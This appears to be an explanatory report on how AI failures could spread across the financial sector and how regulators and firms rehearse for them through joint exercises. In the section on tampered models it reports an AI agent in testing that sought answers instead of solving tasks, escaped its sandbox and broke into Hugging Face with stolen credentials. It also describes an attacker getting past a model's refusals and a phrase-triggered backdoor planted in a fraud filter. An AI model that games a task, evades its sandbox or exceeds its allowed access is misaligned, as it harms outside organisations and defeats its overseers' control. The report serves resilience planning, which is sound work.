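# Sector-wide exercises for AI failures that spread between organisations

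## What a sector exercise is, and why AI failures call for one

A sector exercise is a rehearsal in which many organisations in one industry, often with their regulators, respond together to an invented incident. Banks, market infrastructures and grid operators have held such exercises for years, because some failures spread too widely for any single firm to contain. If an AI system that many organisations depend on fails, the failure could spread just as widely.

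A recent outage illustrates the problem, although it had nothing to do with AI. On 20 October 2026, Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, broke down in London. Customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who reported problems, according to *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026). The cause was a power fault in a single "availability zone", one of the separate sites into which a cloud company divides a region. The outage also disrupted courts and websites, and Revolut's app and cards were still not working fully at five in the afternoon, according to *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026). Monzo, another app-based bank, has built a completely separate backup bank for such outages.

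A bank without a second bank in reserve falls back on its contingency plan. Most such plans share a weakness, which Denmark's central bank describes in Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026): they assume that the rest of the sector is working normally. Suppliers answer the phone, other banks can receive payments, the shared infrastructure runs. The central bank thinks this a reasonable way to write a usable plan. But the assumption breaks down when several banks lose the same supplier on the same morning. (The Danish observation comes from a test built around manipulated trading data, so it carries over to AI by analogy.)

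### The basic terms

A firm's supplier is its third party, and that supplier's own supplier is a fourth party. If a bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a software company that runs it on an AI developer's language model, the software company is the bank's third party and the developer is its fourth. The bank may have no contract with the developer and may not know its name. British financial regulators had a similar difficulty until 13 July 2026, because they could reach cloud companies only through the obligations of the banks that used them. Since then they have overseen four large cloud providers directly. *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the change.

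A financial market infrastructure (FMI) is a shared system for payment, clearing or settlement. A clearing house, for example, steps between the buyer and the seller of a contract, so each deals with the clearing house and neither has to worry about the other going bust.

Failures reach many firms in two ways. In a common-cause failure, several organisations fail at the same time because they share one faulty component or supplier, as the banks did in October when their cloud company lost power. In a cascading failure, one organisation's failure causes failures in others. For example, a bank that cannot send payments leaves a second bank short of money it was counting on, and the second bank then holds back payments of its own. Repairing the shared component removes the source of a common-cause failure, but a cascade can continue after the first firm has recovered.

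The organisers of an exercise advance the scenario with injects, which are pieces of news, data or messages that they give to the participants. An inject might be an invented email, arriving at 10.15, in which a cloud supplier says that service will not return today. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. It might record that four banks had no out-of-hours number for the clearing house, and name the person who will compile a contact list.

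An AI incident is an event in which an AI system fails or misbehaves, or someone attacks it or uses it in an attack, and people have to intervene. Examples include a fraud filter that suddenly blocks thousands of legitimate payments and a break-in that criminals planned and carried out with the help of a language model.

### What a firm cannot learn by testing alone

Firms rehearse their plans on their own, and those rehearsals are useful. But Danmarks Nationalbank points out that while a firm can test its own preparedness this way, it cannot learn how its shortcomings and actions affect others, or how theirs affect it. These actions are ordinary crisis measures, such as closing off access, serving some customers first, or limiting a service.

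Suppose ten banks use the same AI model to screen payments for fraud, and the model starts misclassifying them. Each bank plans to disconnect the model and send doubtful payments to human reviewers. Bank A rehearses this plan alone. Its reviewers clear the backlog by evening, its customers wait a few hours, and its managers consider the exercise a success. Nobody in the room represents the firms waiting for Bank A's money, so nobody notices that its precaution has harmed another bank, which needed the money at noon to make its own payments.

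Suppose that all ten banks also plan to switch to the same second supplier, which has room for only three new clients at short notice. Each bank tests its plan separately and passes, but in a real failure seven banks have no replacement. None of them made a mistake in its own test, but all ten plans relied on the same three places. Danmarks Nationalbank asks firms that depend on a supplier serving many others in the sector whether they have an agreement about who comes first, and whether they have considered that the others will want the same thing.

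A regulator could probably find the clash over spare capacity with far less effort by collecting the ten plans and adding up the capacity they rely on. But it would learn much less from the plans about what people do when they are short of time and information. A bank may cut off a counterparty hours earlier than its plan provides for because its treasurer has heard a rumour. Two banks may give the public contradictory explanations of the same fault. To see such behaviour before a real failure, the organisers have to put the firms under pressure together.

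### A short history

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security set out to help the financial sector prepare for events that could disable whole markets. This led to Quantum Dawn, a series of exercises that the department first ran in 2011 and later asked SIFMA, a trade association of the American securities industry, to take over. SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises* lists an exercise every two years from 2011, with the eighth in 2025. Banks, asset managers and financial market infrastructures have taken part alongside the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The scenarios have included ransomware (malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays), corrupted data and "AI-enabled disruption", and SIFMA publishes after-action reports.

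Britain has its own series, SIMEX, in which the financial authorities and the industry rehearse a disruption of the whole sector. Exercises devoted to AI came much later. On 13 June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion that touches no real systems. This one lasted four hours and included more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, as WaterISAC told its members in *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). WaterISAC is the American water sector's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Firms in a sector exchange warnings about threats through their ISAC, which is part of what such exercises rehearse.

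### Three roles for AI in a scenario

"An exercise about AI" can mean three quite different things, depending on what the AI does in the story.

In an exercise, the component that fails can be an AI model. For example, a supplier updates a model that many banks use, and the new version misreads a common type of transaction. The participants have to work out whether the output is wrong, who can tell, who has the authority to switch the model off, and what will do its work in the meantime.

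Attackers can use AI against systems that may contain no AI themselves. Automation makes attacks faster and lets attackers target several firms at once, a danger that Danmarks Nationalbank also notes. Participants would mostly respond as they would to other cyberattacks, by isolating the affected machines, fixing the vulnerability and restoring the data, but they may have much less time to do it.

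A crisis team can also use AI as a tool in its response, for example to search records of network activity or draft messages to customers. Participants then have to decide how far to trust it and how they would manage without it. A scenario can combine these roles, and the hardest combination may be when the crisis team relies on the same model that has just failed.

Most exercises so far have treated AI as a tool for attackers or responders, and few have made it the component that fails. This judgement is based on organisers' descriptions of their scenarios, not on a count, but the British material clearly leans towards attackers' use of AI. An industry taskforce on AI, under a resilience group that the Bank of England co-chairs, has published two scenarios for firms to test themselves against. Both involve attackers using new AI technologies, according to Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC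 inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. The Bank also intends to include threats from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) in its 2027 test of operational resilience. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes that plan in terms of sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. The 2024 CISA exercise is a partial exception, since its fictional incident struck an AI-enabled system.

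The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published that January, had instead called on regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms could prepare for market shocks that automated systems can set off without an attack. Meg Hillier, the MP who chairs the committee, said she did "not feel confident" that the financial system was ready for a major AI-related incident, as Insurance Journal reported. Breeden replied in April that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with counterparts abroad to develop simulations of how AI trading agents might all move the same way at once. Those simulations are useful research, but they give no practice to the people who would have to step in.

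Because of this distinction, findings from an exercise on one kind of incident may not apply to the other. A bank that has shown it can restore its data after an AI-assisted break-in has learned little about whether it would notice a shared model making errors without obvious signs of failure.

### How far UK finance already depends on AI

About three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI when the Treasury Committee reported, for tasks ranging from insurance claims to credit assessments. That is in line with the 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Bank runs this survey every two years with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. The 2022 figure was 58%. The newest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October 2026 and found that 86%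 of the 196 firms that responded were using AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the two regulators' caution that the three percentages do not make a clean trend, because the respondents and the scope changed between surveys.

They do not describe the average financial firm either. In a broader government survey in early 2025, only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Firm size probably explains part of the gap between that 21% and the regulators' higher figure, since large firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. The regulators' figure is arguably more relevant to planning a sector exercise, because trouble at a large bank spreads to more firms.

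Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps rather than only answer questions. Most agents supported human decisions. Some 46% of the firms had agents that could execute actions within fixed rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Breeden's letter, written half a year earlier, similarly said that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the financial system, though the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

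Firms in the survey increasingly rely on outside suppliers for AI, which is a reason not to put off an exercise about a failing AI component. Third parties provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35%. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of all the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. The conditions for a common-cause failure are therefore already building up, even though people still make nearly all the important decisions. Human decision-makers do not remove the danger if many of them are getting advice from the same faulty model at once.

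Firms also know rather little about the AI they have bought. Only 24% said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to a summary of a Financial Times report on the survey by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). The survey covered only about a hundred firms, and the answers were self-reported. Still, if a widely used model did go wrong, most banks would have to ask the same few suppliers the same urgent questions on the same day. A bank that rehearses alone doesn't test how long it would wait for answers when other banks are asking too.

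## How an AI failure spreads from one organisation to others

AI failures can spread between organisations by at least five routes, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about another. A bank that phones its AI supplier and gets no answer doesn't yet know what kind of failure it is facing. The supplier may have had an outage. But the bank may also have downloaded a model that someone tampered with, or its trading software may be selling the same shares as everyone else's because all the models respond to news in the same way.

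### One supplier, many customers

The simplest route starts with a fault at a company that supplies many firms with a model, or with the computing power to run it. If the fault is an outage, the model stops answering and every firm using it notices within minutes. A bad update is harder to spot, because the model still answers promptly but some of the answers are wrong. A bank's payment screening system might start to miss a type of fraud it used to catch, and the first sign could be a rise in customer complaints a week later. Each bank sees only its own complaints, so each will probably start by looking for a fault in its own systems.

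A supplier can limit the damage by giving an update to a few customers first and keeping the old version ready. The AI developer OpenAI similarly recommends deploying new models gradually, monitoring them closely and being able to reverse the deployment. Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) report this advice in *When machines attack*, a September paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements. Customers can also test each new version on past payments before they adopt it. These steps do not help in an outage, when a bank needs a second supplier, an older filter or human reviewers.

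Organisations can also lose access to an AI supplier without any technical fault. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, another AI developer, released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected organisations. Three days later a US export control directive led it to disable both for all foreign users. According to Crisanto and colleagues, officials were worried that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find flaws in software. Anthropic added a safeguard, and foreign users regained access on 1 July. This was a mild case, because few firms can have built anything important on a three-day-old model. If the directive had covered models that foreign banks had relied on for a year, the banks would have lost access with no fault for their engineers to repair. Australia's prudential regulator lists this "sovereign access" risk alongside cyber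 risk and concentration. A second supplier offers no protection against it if both suppliers are subject to the same government.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) adds the precautionary shutdown, in which a supplier takes a shared service offline because it fears an attack. This looks like any other outage to customers.

### Ten banks and two suppliers

An invented example shows how much a shared supplier changes the odds. Ten banks each use an AI system to screen payments, and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a given period. Suppose first that the systems have nothing in common, so that they fail independently. The chance that exactly k banks fail is then

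C(10, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k banks out of ten. Adding up the results for five to ten banks gives about 0.0000007, so the chance that five or more fail together is about 7 in 10 million.

Now suppose that six of the banks use the same provider, Provider A, which has a 2% chance of failing. These six lose their screens only when A fails. If A keeps running, only the other four banks can lose theirs. The chance that five or more banks lose their screens is therefore the chance that A fails, 2%, which is about 27,000 times higher than before.

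No individual bank would notice the difference, since each still has a 2% chance of losing its screen. The sector would even have fewer incidents. If the other four banks remain independent, the chance that at least one bank loses its screen drops from about 18% to about 10%. Sharing a provider replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones, so a sector can have a good record for years and still be badly exposed to a large failure.

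When banks' backup plans all rely on the same spare capacity, some banks may be left without a replacement provider, and the sudden load can make the backup provider fail too. For example, six banks use provider A and four use provider B, and each bank puts 10 units of load on its provider. B therefore carries 40 units, and it has capacity for 52. All six of A's customers plan to switch to B automatically if A fails. Each has checked that B has room for one more bank, which would bring its load to 50 units. But when A fails, all six switch at once. B faces 100 units and fails too, so all ten banks are down, including the four that never dealt with A.

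Each plan was sound on its own, but the sector would have done better with no failover, because only six banks would have lost their screens. If B had accepted one of those six and turned the other five away, only five would have lost them. B would have needed a rule for choosing which bank to accept, and the other five would have needed another fallback.

The example is too simple to predict how often a real sector would fail. The 2% is invented, and the example assumes that the banks are all the same size, that a system either works or doesn't, and that the banks using A have no faults of their own. Real services often slow down or reject requests before they collapse, and a provider may be able to add capacity, so B might survive. But the example also treats A and B as unconnected, and two rival AI suppliers may well rent their computers from the same cloud company. Three companies account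 for most of the cloud and computing relationships in the British survey, so a bank's backup could fail at the same time as its main supplier. The example also ignores payments between the banks and the cash shortages that would follow a failure.

### A tampered model or dataset

Banks and their suppliers can build on models and datasets that others have published for anyone to download. An attacker who alters one of these can reach everyone who uses it. For example, the attacker might plant examples in a training dataset so that a fraud filter works normally except that it approves any payment with a certain phrase in its reference line. Accuracy tests on ordinary payments would probably miss this, because those payments don't contain the phrase. The first sign would be unexplained losses at several firms whose systems all appeared to be working normally.

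Taking the original file offline would not end the incident. Each firm has its own copy, which it may have renamed and retrained on its own data, so each must find and remove that copy itself. To do so, it needs a list of the models it runs and where they came from. A digital signature lets a firm check that a file hasn't changed since the publisher released it, but this doesn't help if the publisher's training data was poisoned. A more general precaution is to limit what a downloaded model can approve without a second check.

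In recent warnings from the financial sector, the closest thing to a real case is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI system must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see what the agent could do. Instead of solving the tasks, the agent searched for the answers. It used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to run its own code on the company's systems. Crisanto and colleagues write that Hugging Face found the agent had gained limited access to internal datasets and credentials, but found no changes to public-facing resources.

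The agent got inside a company that distributes models to a great many organisations. It wasn't trying to poison a model, and nobody downloaded a poisoned one, but an intruder with a different aim might have altered the models.

### Models that react alike

Herding, when many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time, can happen without any broken component. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, thinks AI agents could amplify market swings even if each works as intended. Agents that manage people's savings could have a similar effect on a bank by moving deposits out faster than its managers or regulators can respond. The symptom would be a sudden fall in prices or deposits with no outage or attacker to explain it.

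Funds that share a model lose the differences in judgement that can stop a price fall partway. Suppose ten funds with different models hold the same share, and each fund's selling lowers the price by 0.8% of its starting value. The first fund sells once the price has fallen 1%, the second at 2%, and so on up to 10%. Bad news takes 1% off the price, so the first fund sells, the fall reaches 1.8%, and the selling stops. If all ten had used the first fund's model, they would all have sold, and the price would have fallen 9%. Using different models gives only partial protection, because if the news had taken 2% off the price, six of the ten funds would have sold one after another. If all ten had used the last fund's model, none would have sold in either case.

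The evidence that AI traders would behave like this is still thin. A simulation from the Wharton School, an American business school, found that trading programs could drift into manipulating prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's moves, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网. This is evidence of tacit collusion rather than herding, since the programs were not all rushing to sell, but it suggests that trading programs can coordinate without being told to.

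The Bank of England hopes to learn more about herding from Project Logos, which it is running with the Bank for International Settlements. Agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, where central banks can observe them. Breeden wrote that the Bank's simulation work could also explore remedies, such as agents whose objectives include public policy goals. A more familiar remedy is for an exchange to halt trading when prices fall too fast. A halt gives people time to think, but it does not make the models' decisions less alike when trading resumes.

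For now, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, 凤凰网 reports. The July Bank of England report similarly found that trading firms were using more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance. The Bank expects this to change if AI starts to beat traditional models in tests.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's AI agent misreads an invoice for 90,000 yen as one for 90,000 pounds and tells the bank to pay. The bank's agent sends the money because the instruction is valid and comes from an authorised customer. The recipient's agent records the 90,000 pounds as income and uses it to pay the recipient's own bills. Only the first agent made a mistake, but the others passed it on because it arrived in the proper form. The first person to notice might be an accountant at a third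 company whose books don't balance, after the money has been spent.

This is a cascading failure, and it can happen even if the three firms share no supplier. The July Bank of England report draws on work by the International Monetary Fund to explain why payments are sensitive to this kind of failure. Payment systems have to produce certain, predictable outcomes, but AI systems are probabilistic and may handle the same case differently on different days. If firms have to reverse a batch of payments, someone also has to find the cash to cover them in the meantime.

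Tracing the error may be slow. Business Quarter notes that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it was acting for and what authority it had. The FPC regards accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved. Some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, which removes that link entirely but also loses the convenience of using agents.

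A person who approved every step would probably have caught the invoice. But Breeden said in June that relying on "a human in the loop" for everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic (quoted in teiss, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*). Crisanto and colleagues favour narrower controls: human approval for high-impact actions only, logs of what agents do, limits on the tools and outside systems they can reach, and a reliable way to stop them. Stopping an agent does not recall the instructions it has already sent, so the firms that receive them need a way to hold suspicious ones and a contact at the sender whom they can ring.

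### A flaw in software that everybody runs

Most firms run some of the same software, so they share its flaws. Many of those flaws have gone unnoticed for years because finding them took scarce skill and a lot of time. Frontier AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used its Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them to the people who maintain it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, about twenty times its normal rate. These figures come from the July Bank of England report.

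Many firms can then be harmed at once in two ways. Attackers may learn of a flaw and use it against all the firms before they have installed the correction, or patch, or the firms may break their own systems by patching in a hurry. The Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), told the Treasury Committee in July that frontier AI could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use, because faster and more frequent changes raise the risk of errors and outages.

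AI has sped up the search for software flaws more than the work of fixing them. After someone reports a flaw, a bank still has to confirm it, judge its severity, find every system that contains it, assign the repair, test the patch and install it without disrupting live services. Organisations were struggling with this before the new models arrived. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed as critical, down from 38% a year earlier, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon that Crisanto and colleagues cite. The resilience group that the Bank co-chairs now expects the time for repairs to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases hours.

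Tests from the spring show what attackers may be able to do. Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. It also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in six out of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 14 to 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Bailey wrote on 9 July that the results did not show that the models could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world. Later that month, an agent broke into Hugging Face's real systems, which weakens this caveat. Crisanto and colleagues call the incident preliminary evidence that abilities seen in tests can carry over. They add that it does not directly reflect the risk from publicly available tools, because OpenAI had removed the normal safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power.

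An earlier case involved tools that anyone could buy. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies, using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. The attacker took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got round the refusals. Ordinary precautions, such as installing patches and changing passwords, could have closed many of the security gaps.

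The main way to stop this route is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, later adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The head start may be short, because the July report estimated that the best openly downloadable models were only four to eight months behind. The US government is setting up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate how flaws are found, checked and patched across critical infrastructure. Coordination matters because suppliers may have too few engineers to help all their customers at once, much as Provider B had too little computing capacity. If every bank installs the same faulty patch on the same night, the patch could also spread failure in the same way as any other bad update from a shared supplier.

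### Which routes are already open

In April 2025 the FPC listed four concerns about AI: its use in the core decisions of banks and insurers, its use in financial markets, operational problems at AI suppliers, and the changing cyber threat. The first two depend on how much authority financial firms give to AI. The cyber threat can grow even if they give it none, and by the summer of 2026 it had become the most prominent of the four. At the end of June Breeden called the step change in AI's cyber capabilities her "most proximate" concern about AI and financial stability, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*. The July report described the effects on payments and trading as less immediate and in some cases more speculative.

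It also described three ways the cyber threat could develop. In the best case, defenders stay ahead of attackers. In the middle case, large firms cope, but disruption reaches them through smaller shared suppliers, common software or sectors such as telecoms. In the worst case, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows sharply, and attackers exploit the same weakness at several firms at once. Firms have to patch much faster in all three cases.

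In the next edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the FPC was more worried. It said that AI capabilities had continued to grow, that cyber and operational risks were a more prominent threat, and that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same month, similarly warned of rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers.

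On this evidence, two of the routes are current risks. Firms already face a faster flow of flaws in shared software, and they depend on a few suppliers, one of which cut off its foreign customers in June. Herding by AI traders is still a future risk, and so, for the most part, are errors that pass between financial firms' agents. The FPC still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. It is harder to say whether poisoned data and tampered models are a current risk, because none of the FPC's four headings is specifically about them and the Hugging Face break-in was similar but not an example. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because a well-made poisoned model would show no sign of tampering.

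The routes that depend on agents could also open quickly, because a firm that already runs an agent can probably give it more authority in an afternoon, whereas becoming dependent on a cloud company takes years. In the Bank's survey, 22% of the firms that answered in full had agents with "conditional autonomy", a step beyond acting within fixed rules.

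## Exercise formats and who takes part

An exercise that prepares people well for an outage at an AI supplier can leave them unprepared for a model that keeps running but makes mistakes. Organisers choose from five main formats and often combine them. The formats differ mainly in whether the time pressure, the computer systems and the effects of one firm's decisions on the others are real. Apart from some tabletop exercises, the best-documented examples concern cyberattacks, the loss of a main site or market shocks, so their lessons apply to AI failures only by analogy.

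### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is the cheapest format and the easiest to arrange. The organisers bring together the people who would make decisions in a real crisis, usually for a few hours, and a facilitator describes a situation. For example, three banks might notice on a Monday morning that their shared fraud model is approving payments it would have blocked on Friday. The facilitator asks each bank what it would do, then reads out an inject (a new development in the scenario), such as the supplier reporting that it has checked the model and found nothing wrong, and the banks answer again. Someone takes notes, and at the end the group discusses what went badly and who will fix it.

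Such a discussion is useful for exposing confusion about who does what. A bank may assume the supplier will withdraw the faulty version, while the supplier waits for its customers to ask. A lawyer may point out that the manager everyone expects to switch off the model has no authority to do so.

In a discussion-based exercise, a participant can say that the bank would go back to its old fraud filter, but nobody in the room can tell whether that filter still runs, or whether the switch would take ten minutes or two days. If the exercise is about a faulty model, the facilitator also has to tell participants that something is wrong, so they don't practise noticing the fault, which may be the hardest part of a real incident.

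### Real-time simulations

In a real-time simulation, people stay with their own crisis teams. The organisers send them scripted updates, called injects, on a timetable by email, by phone or through a mock news site. The organisers also play the roles of people who aren't taking part, such as customers, journalists and ministers. If Bank A wants to know whether Bank B has the same problem, it has to find and ask the right person at Bank B, who may be on another call.

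The standard crisis exercise, as Danmarks Nationalbank describes it, typically lasts about a day. A "game master" controls the pace, and participants have to react quickly to each new development. The central bank thinks this format creates realistic stress and teaches a lot for the money, but leaves little time to examine how people reach their decisions.

The time pressure exposes problems that people would miss in a calm discussion, such as contradictory public statements or a crisis plan that puts one person in two meetings at once. But a single day is too short to cover the later stages of an incident. After lunch, the organisers may move the scenario forward three days, so participants don't have to deal with the tired staff and growing backlogs of the days in between.

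A simulation also usually follows a script. If a clearing house is scheduled to suspend a bank at 14.00, the suspension happens even if the other participants did something at noon that would have prevented it. A good control team can improvise, but it can't easily work out the combined effect of thirty firms' decisions during the exercise.

### Operational stress tests

An operational stress test takes weeks or months. It tests whether firms, and the sector as a whole, can keep vital services going in a severe scenario or restore them afterwards. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the British series, in which the Bank invites all systemically important firms in rotation and they take part voluntarily. In the 2024 test, firms modelled how an invented disruption would affect them, supplied data, and attended workshops on how they would respond.

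This gives firms time to think of responses that are not in the plan. After its 2022 test on corrupted retail payments data, the Bank concluded that firms should prepare to soften the effects of a failure as well as work around it. For instance, a bank that cannot deliver a customer's wages by another route could offer credit until the money arrives. The current test, which began in April 2026, covers the failure of a cloud provider and other third parties. The Bank has matched it to SIMEX, the sector's joint exercise, and will publish findings in summer 2027.

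#### The Danish test

Danmarks Nationalbank and the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority ran such a test in 2025 and published an unusually detailed account of it in July 2026. They describe it as the first sector-level test of its kind in the EU. An earlier Danish test, in 2023, looked at firms one at a time.

Six of the 11 participants were banks: Danske Bank, Jyske Bank, Nykredit, Sparekassen Kronjylland, SEB and Nordea. Four were technology companies that serve banks: JN Data, BEC, Bankdata and Netcompany Banking Services. The last was VP Securities, the depository that records who owns Danish securities. The organisers chose securities trading because a fault there quickly spreads to firms that did not cause it, and because people rarely think about the connections between firms while everything works.

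In the scenario, an attacker gradually altered trading data over several weeks before anyone noticed. This made recovery much harder than after a simple outage, because backups from those weeks might also contain altered data. The organisers wanted to see how firms would keep working and recover when they couldn't trust their backups. They also wanted to see how firms would restore shared data after each had coped in its own way, and whether the sector's joint crisis plan would fit with the firms' own plans when both were used under pressure.

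Preparation was a large part of the work. Technical and business specialists from the firms joined working groups and helped choose and refine the scenario. The organisers prepared data sets that simulated the corruption, and the firms worked on them before the live sessions. This is clearly better than having a facilitator describe the corruption, because staff have to examine records and decide what is wrong with them. However, firms involved this closely know roughly what is coming, so the test could show more about how they cooperate after discovering a problem than about how soon they would discover it.

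The test then ran in three phases:

- **Preparation.** Each firm received the material, consulted its own people and worked through tabletop exercises.
- **Crisis management.** The firms met, online and in person, for real-time sessions at the moments when they most needed each other. The sector's crisis response group handled reports and messages, as it would in a real crisis, and the firms had to stay in contact between sessions.
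- **Recovery and reopening.** The firms wrote down how they would recover, met for a live workshop to coordinate it, and then evaluated the whole test together.

Throughout the test, firms filled in questionnaires about their decisions, their assumptions and the effects on customers and counterparties. The organisers adjusted the scenario during the test based on the participants' reactions.

Danmarks Nationalbank contrasts "testing fast" with "testing slow". A one-day crisis exercise is fast and tests immediate reactions. In slow testing, a firm can try an approach internally, use it in a live session with the other firms, and then reflect on whether the group could have managed better. Slow testing takes too many people and too much time for a sector to do it often. The Danish test combined the two, with short live sessions of fast testing inside a slow test.

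One of the organisers' four main lessons was that firms struggled to run their own crisis response and contribute to the sector's at the same time. With limited information, the same people had to investigate the incident, make decisions for their own firm and help coordinate everyone else. The authorities found this hard too. Danmarks Nationalbank concludes that everyone needs to settle roles and decision-making powers before a crisis.

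Communication was another problem, because firms with different business models chose different crisis measures, which could confuse customers. If one bank stops trading while another continues, customers may conclude that one of them is hiding something. The media can amplify such suspicions, and mistrust can spread to firms unaffected by the incident.

The exercise showed that no firm could restore normal operations, or even see the whole problem, by itself. Danmarks Nationalbank compares recovery to a puzzle in which each participant holds a piece. The firms had to agree on how to check and compare their data before they could assemble a common record. Some parts of the market might be ready before others.

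The remaining lesson was about reopening. A long shutdown would harm customers and the economy, but reopening early might put false data back into circulation. The scenario affected some firms more than others, so it wasn't clear from the start when and how to reopen. Danmarks Nationalbank thinks a sector decides faster and better if it has discussed and tested its principles for reopening beforehand.

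Three initiatives followed. The sector is writing a joint playbook for a breakdown in securities trading, improving how firms and authorities coordinate public statements, and strengthening its collective planning for other scenarios. The playbook is the most concrete initiative but also the narrowest, and it would be of limited help if a shared payments model failed.

The published results do not include how long recovery took or how much data the firms repaired. Seven participants received individual reports, which are not public. Danmarks Nationalbank also warns that the design of the test affected the results. The results are therefore good evidence of which tasks were difficult, but they only weakly indicate how well the Danish sector would perform them.

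The nearest AI equivalent is a bad model update that goes unnoticed for weeks. In both cases the systems keep running, and wrong records pile up and spread into backups. The comparison is less helpful for recovery. Two parties to a trade can compare their records of it, but if a fraud model wrongly rejects a thousand payments, there may be no second record of the right decisions, and people would have to judge the cases again.

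### Live tests of backup systems

Discussions and simulations don't show whether a backup works, so firms have to use it to find out. SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* describes how the American securities industry tests its backups together every year, in a programme that began in 2003. Firms send test orders and other transactions from their backup sites to exchanges, payment systems and other shared services. The test covers shares, bonds, options, futures, settlement, payments, market data and government debt auctions.

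The 2026 test took place on Saturday 24 October, from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. New York time. The exchanges and other shared services said in July how they would take part, and on 14 September they gave the registered firms scripts for the test. Three coordination calls followed, along with chances to try out the connections in advance. More than 90 entities took part, about as many as SIFMA (2024) had reported two years earlier.

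In 2025, about 100 securities firms and more than 80 market organisations established roughly 1,100 connections, and about 98% of test transactions succeeded. SIFMA (2025) reports that "key third parties" tested their recovery plans alongside the firms and market infrastructures.

Whether 98% is good depends on where the failures were. The sector could probably cope if the failed transactions were scattered among many small connections, but it would have a serious problem if they all involved one important clearing house. SIFMA publishes only the total, so outsiders cannot tell where the failures were.

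The SIFMA test is voluntary, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation SCI requires similar testing by exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading systems. Under Rule 1004, each of them must designate members or participants to join a yearly test of its continuity and recovery plans, and must coordinate that testing with the others. They now hold these tests on the same day as the SIFMA test. In 2025 the testing included simulated trading days and post-trade activity, according to PostTrade 360's *SIFMA's annual drill puts market infrastructure to the test*.

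The rule is a useful precedent for AI exercises because it lets an exchange require important members to take part. A small bank can't require this of the company that supplies its AI model, unless it managed to get that right into the contract.

A live test reveals faults that nobody would think to mention in a discussion, such as an expired password or a backup line that someone disconnected last year. It reveals little about how people would behave in a real failure, because the markets are closed and everyone knows the date, has the script and has had a chance to practise. A firm that connects smoothly in a Saturday test may still take too long to decide to move to its backup site on a busy trading day.

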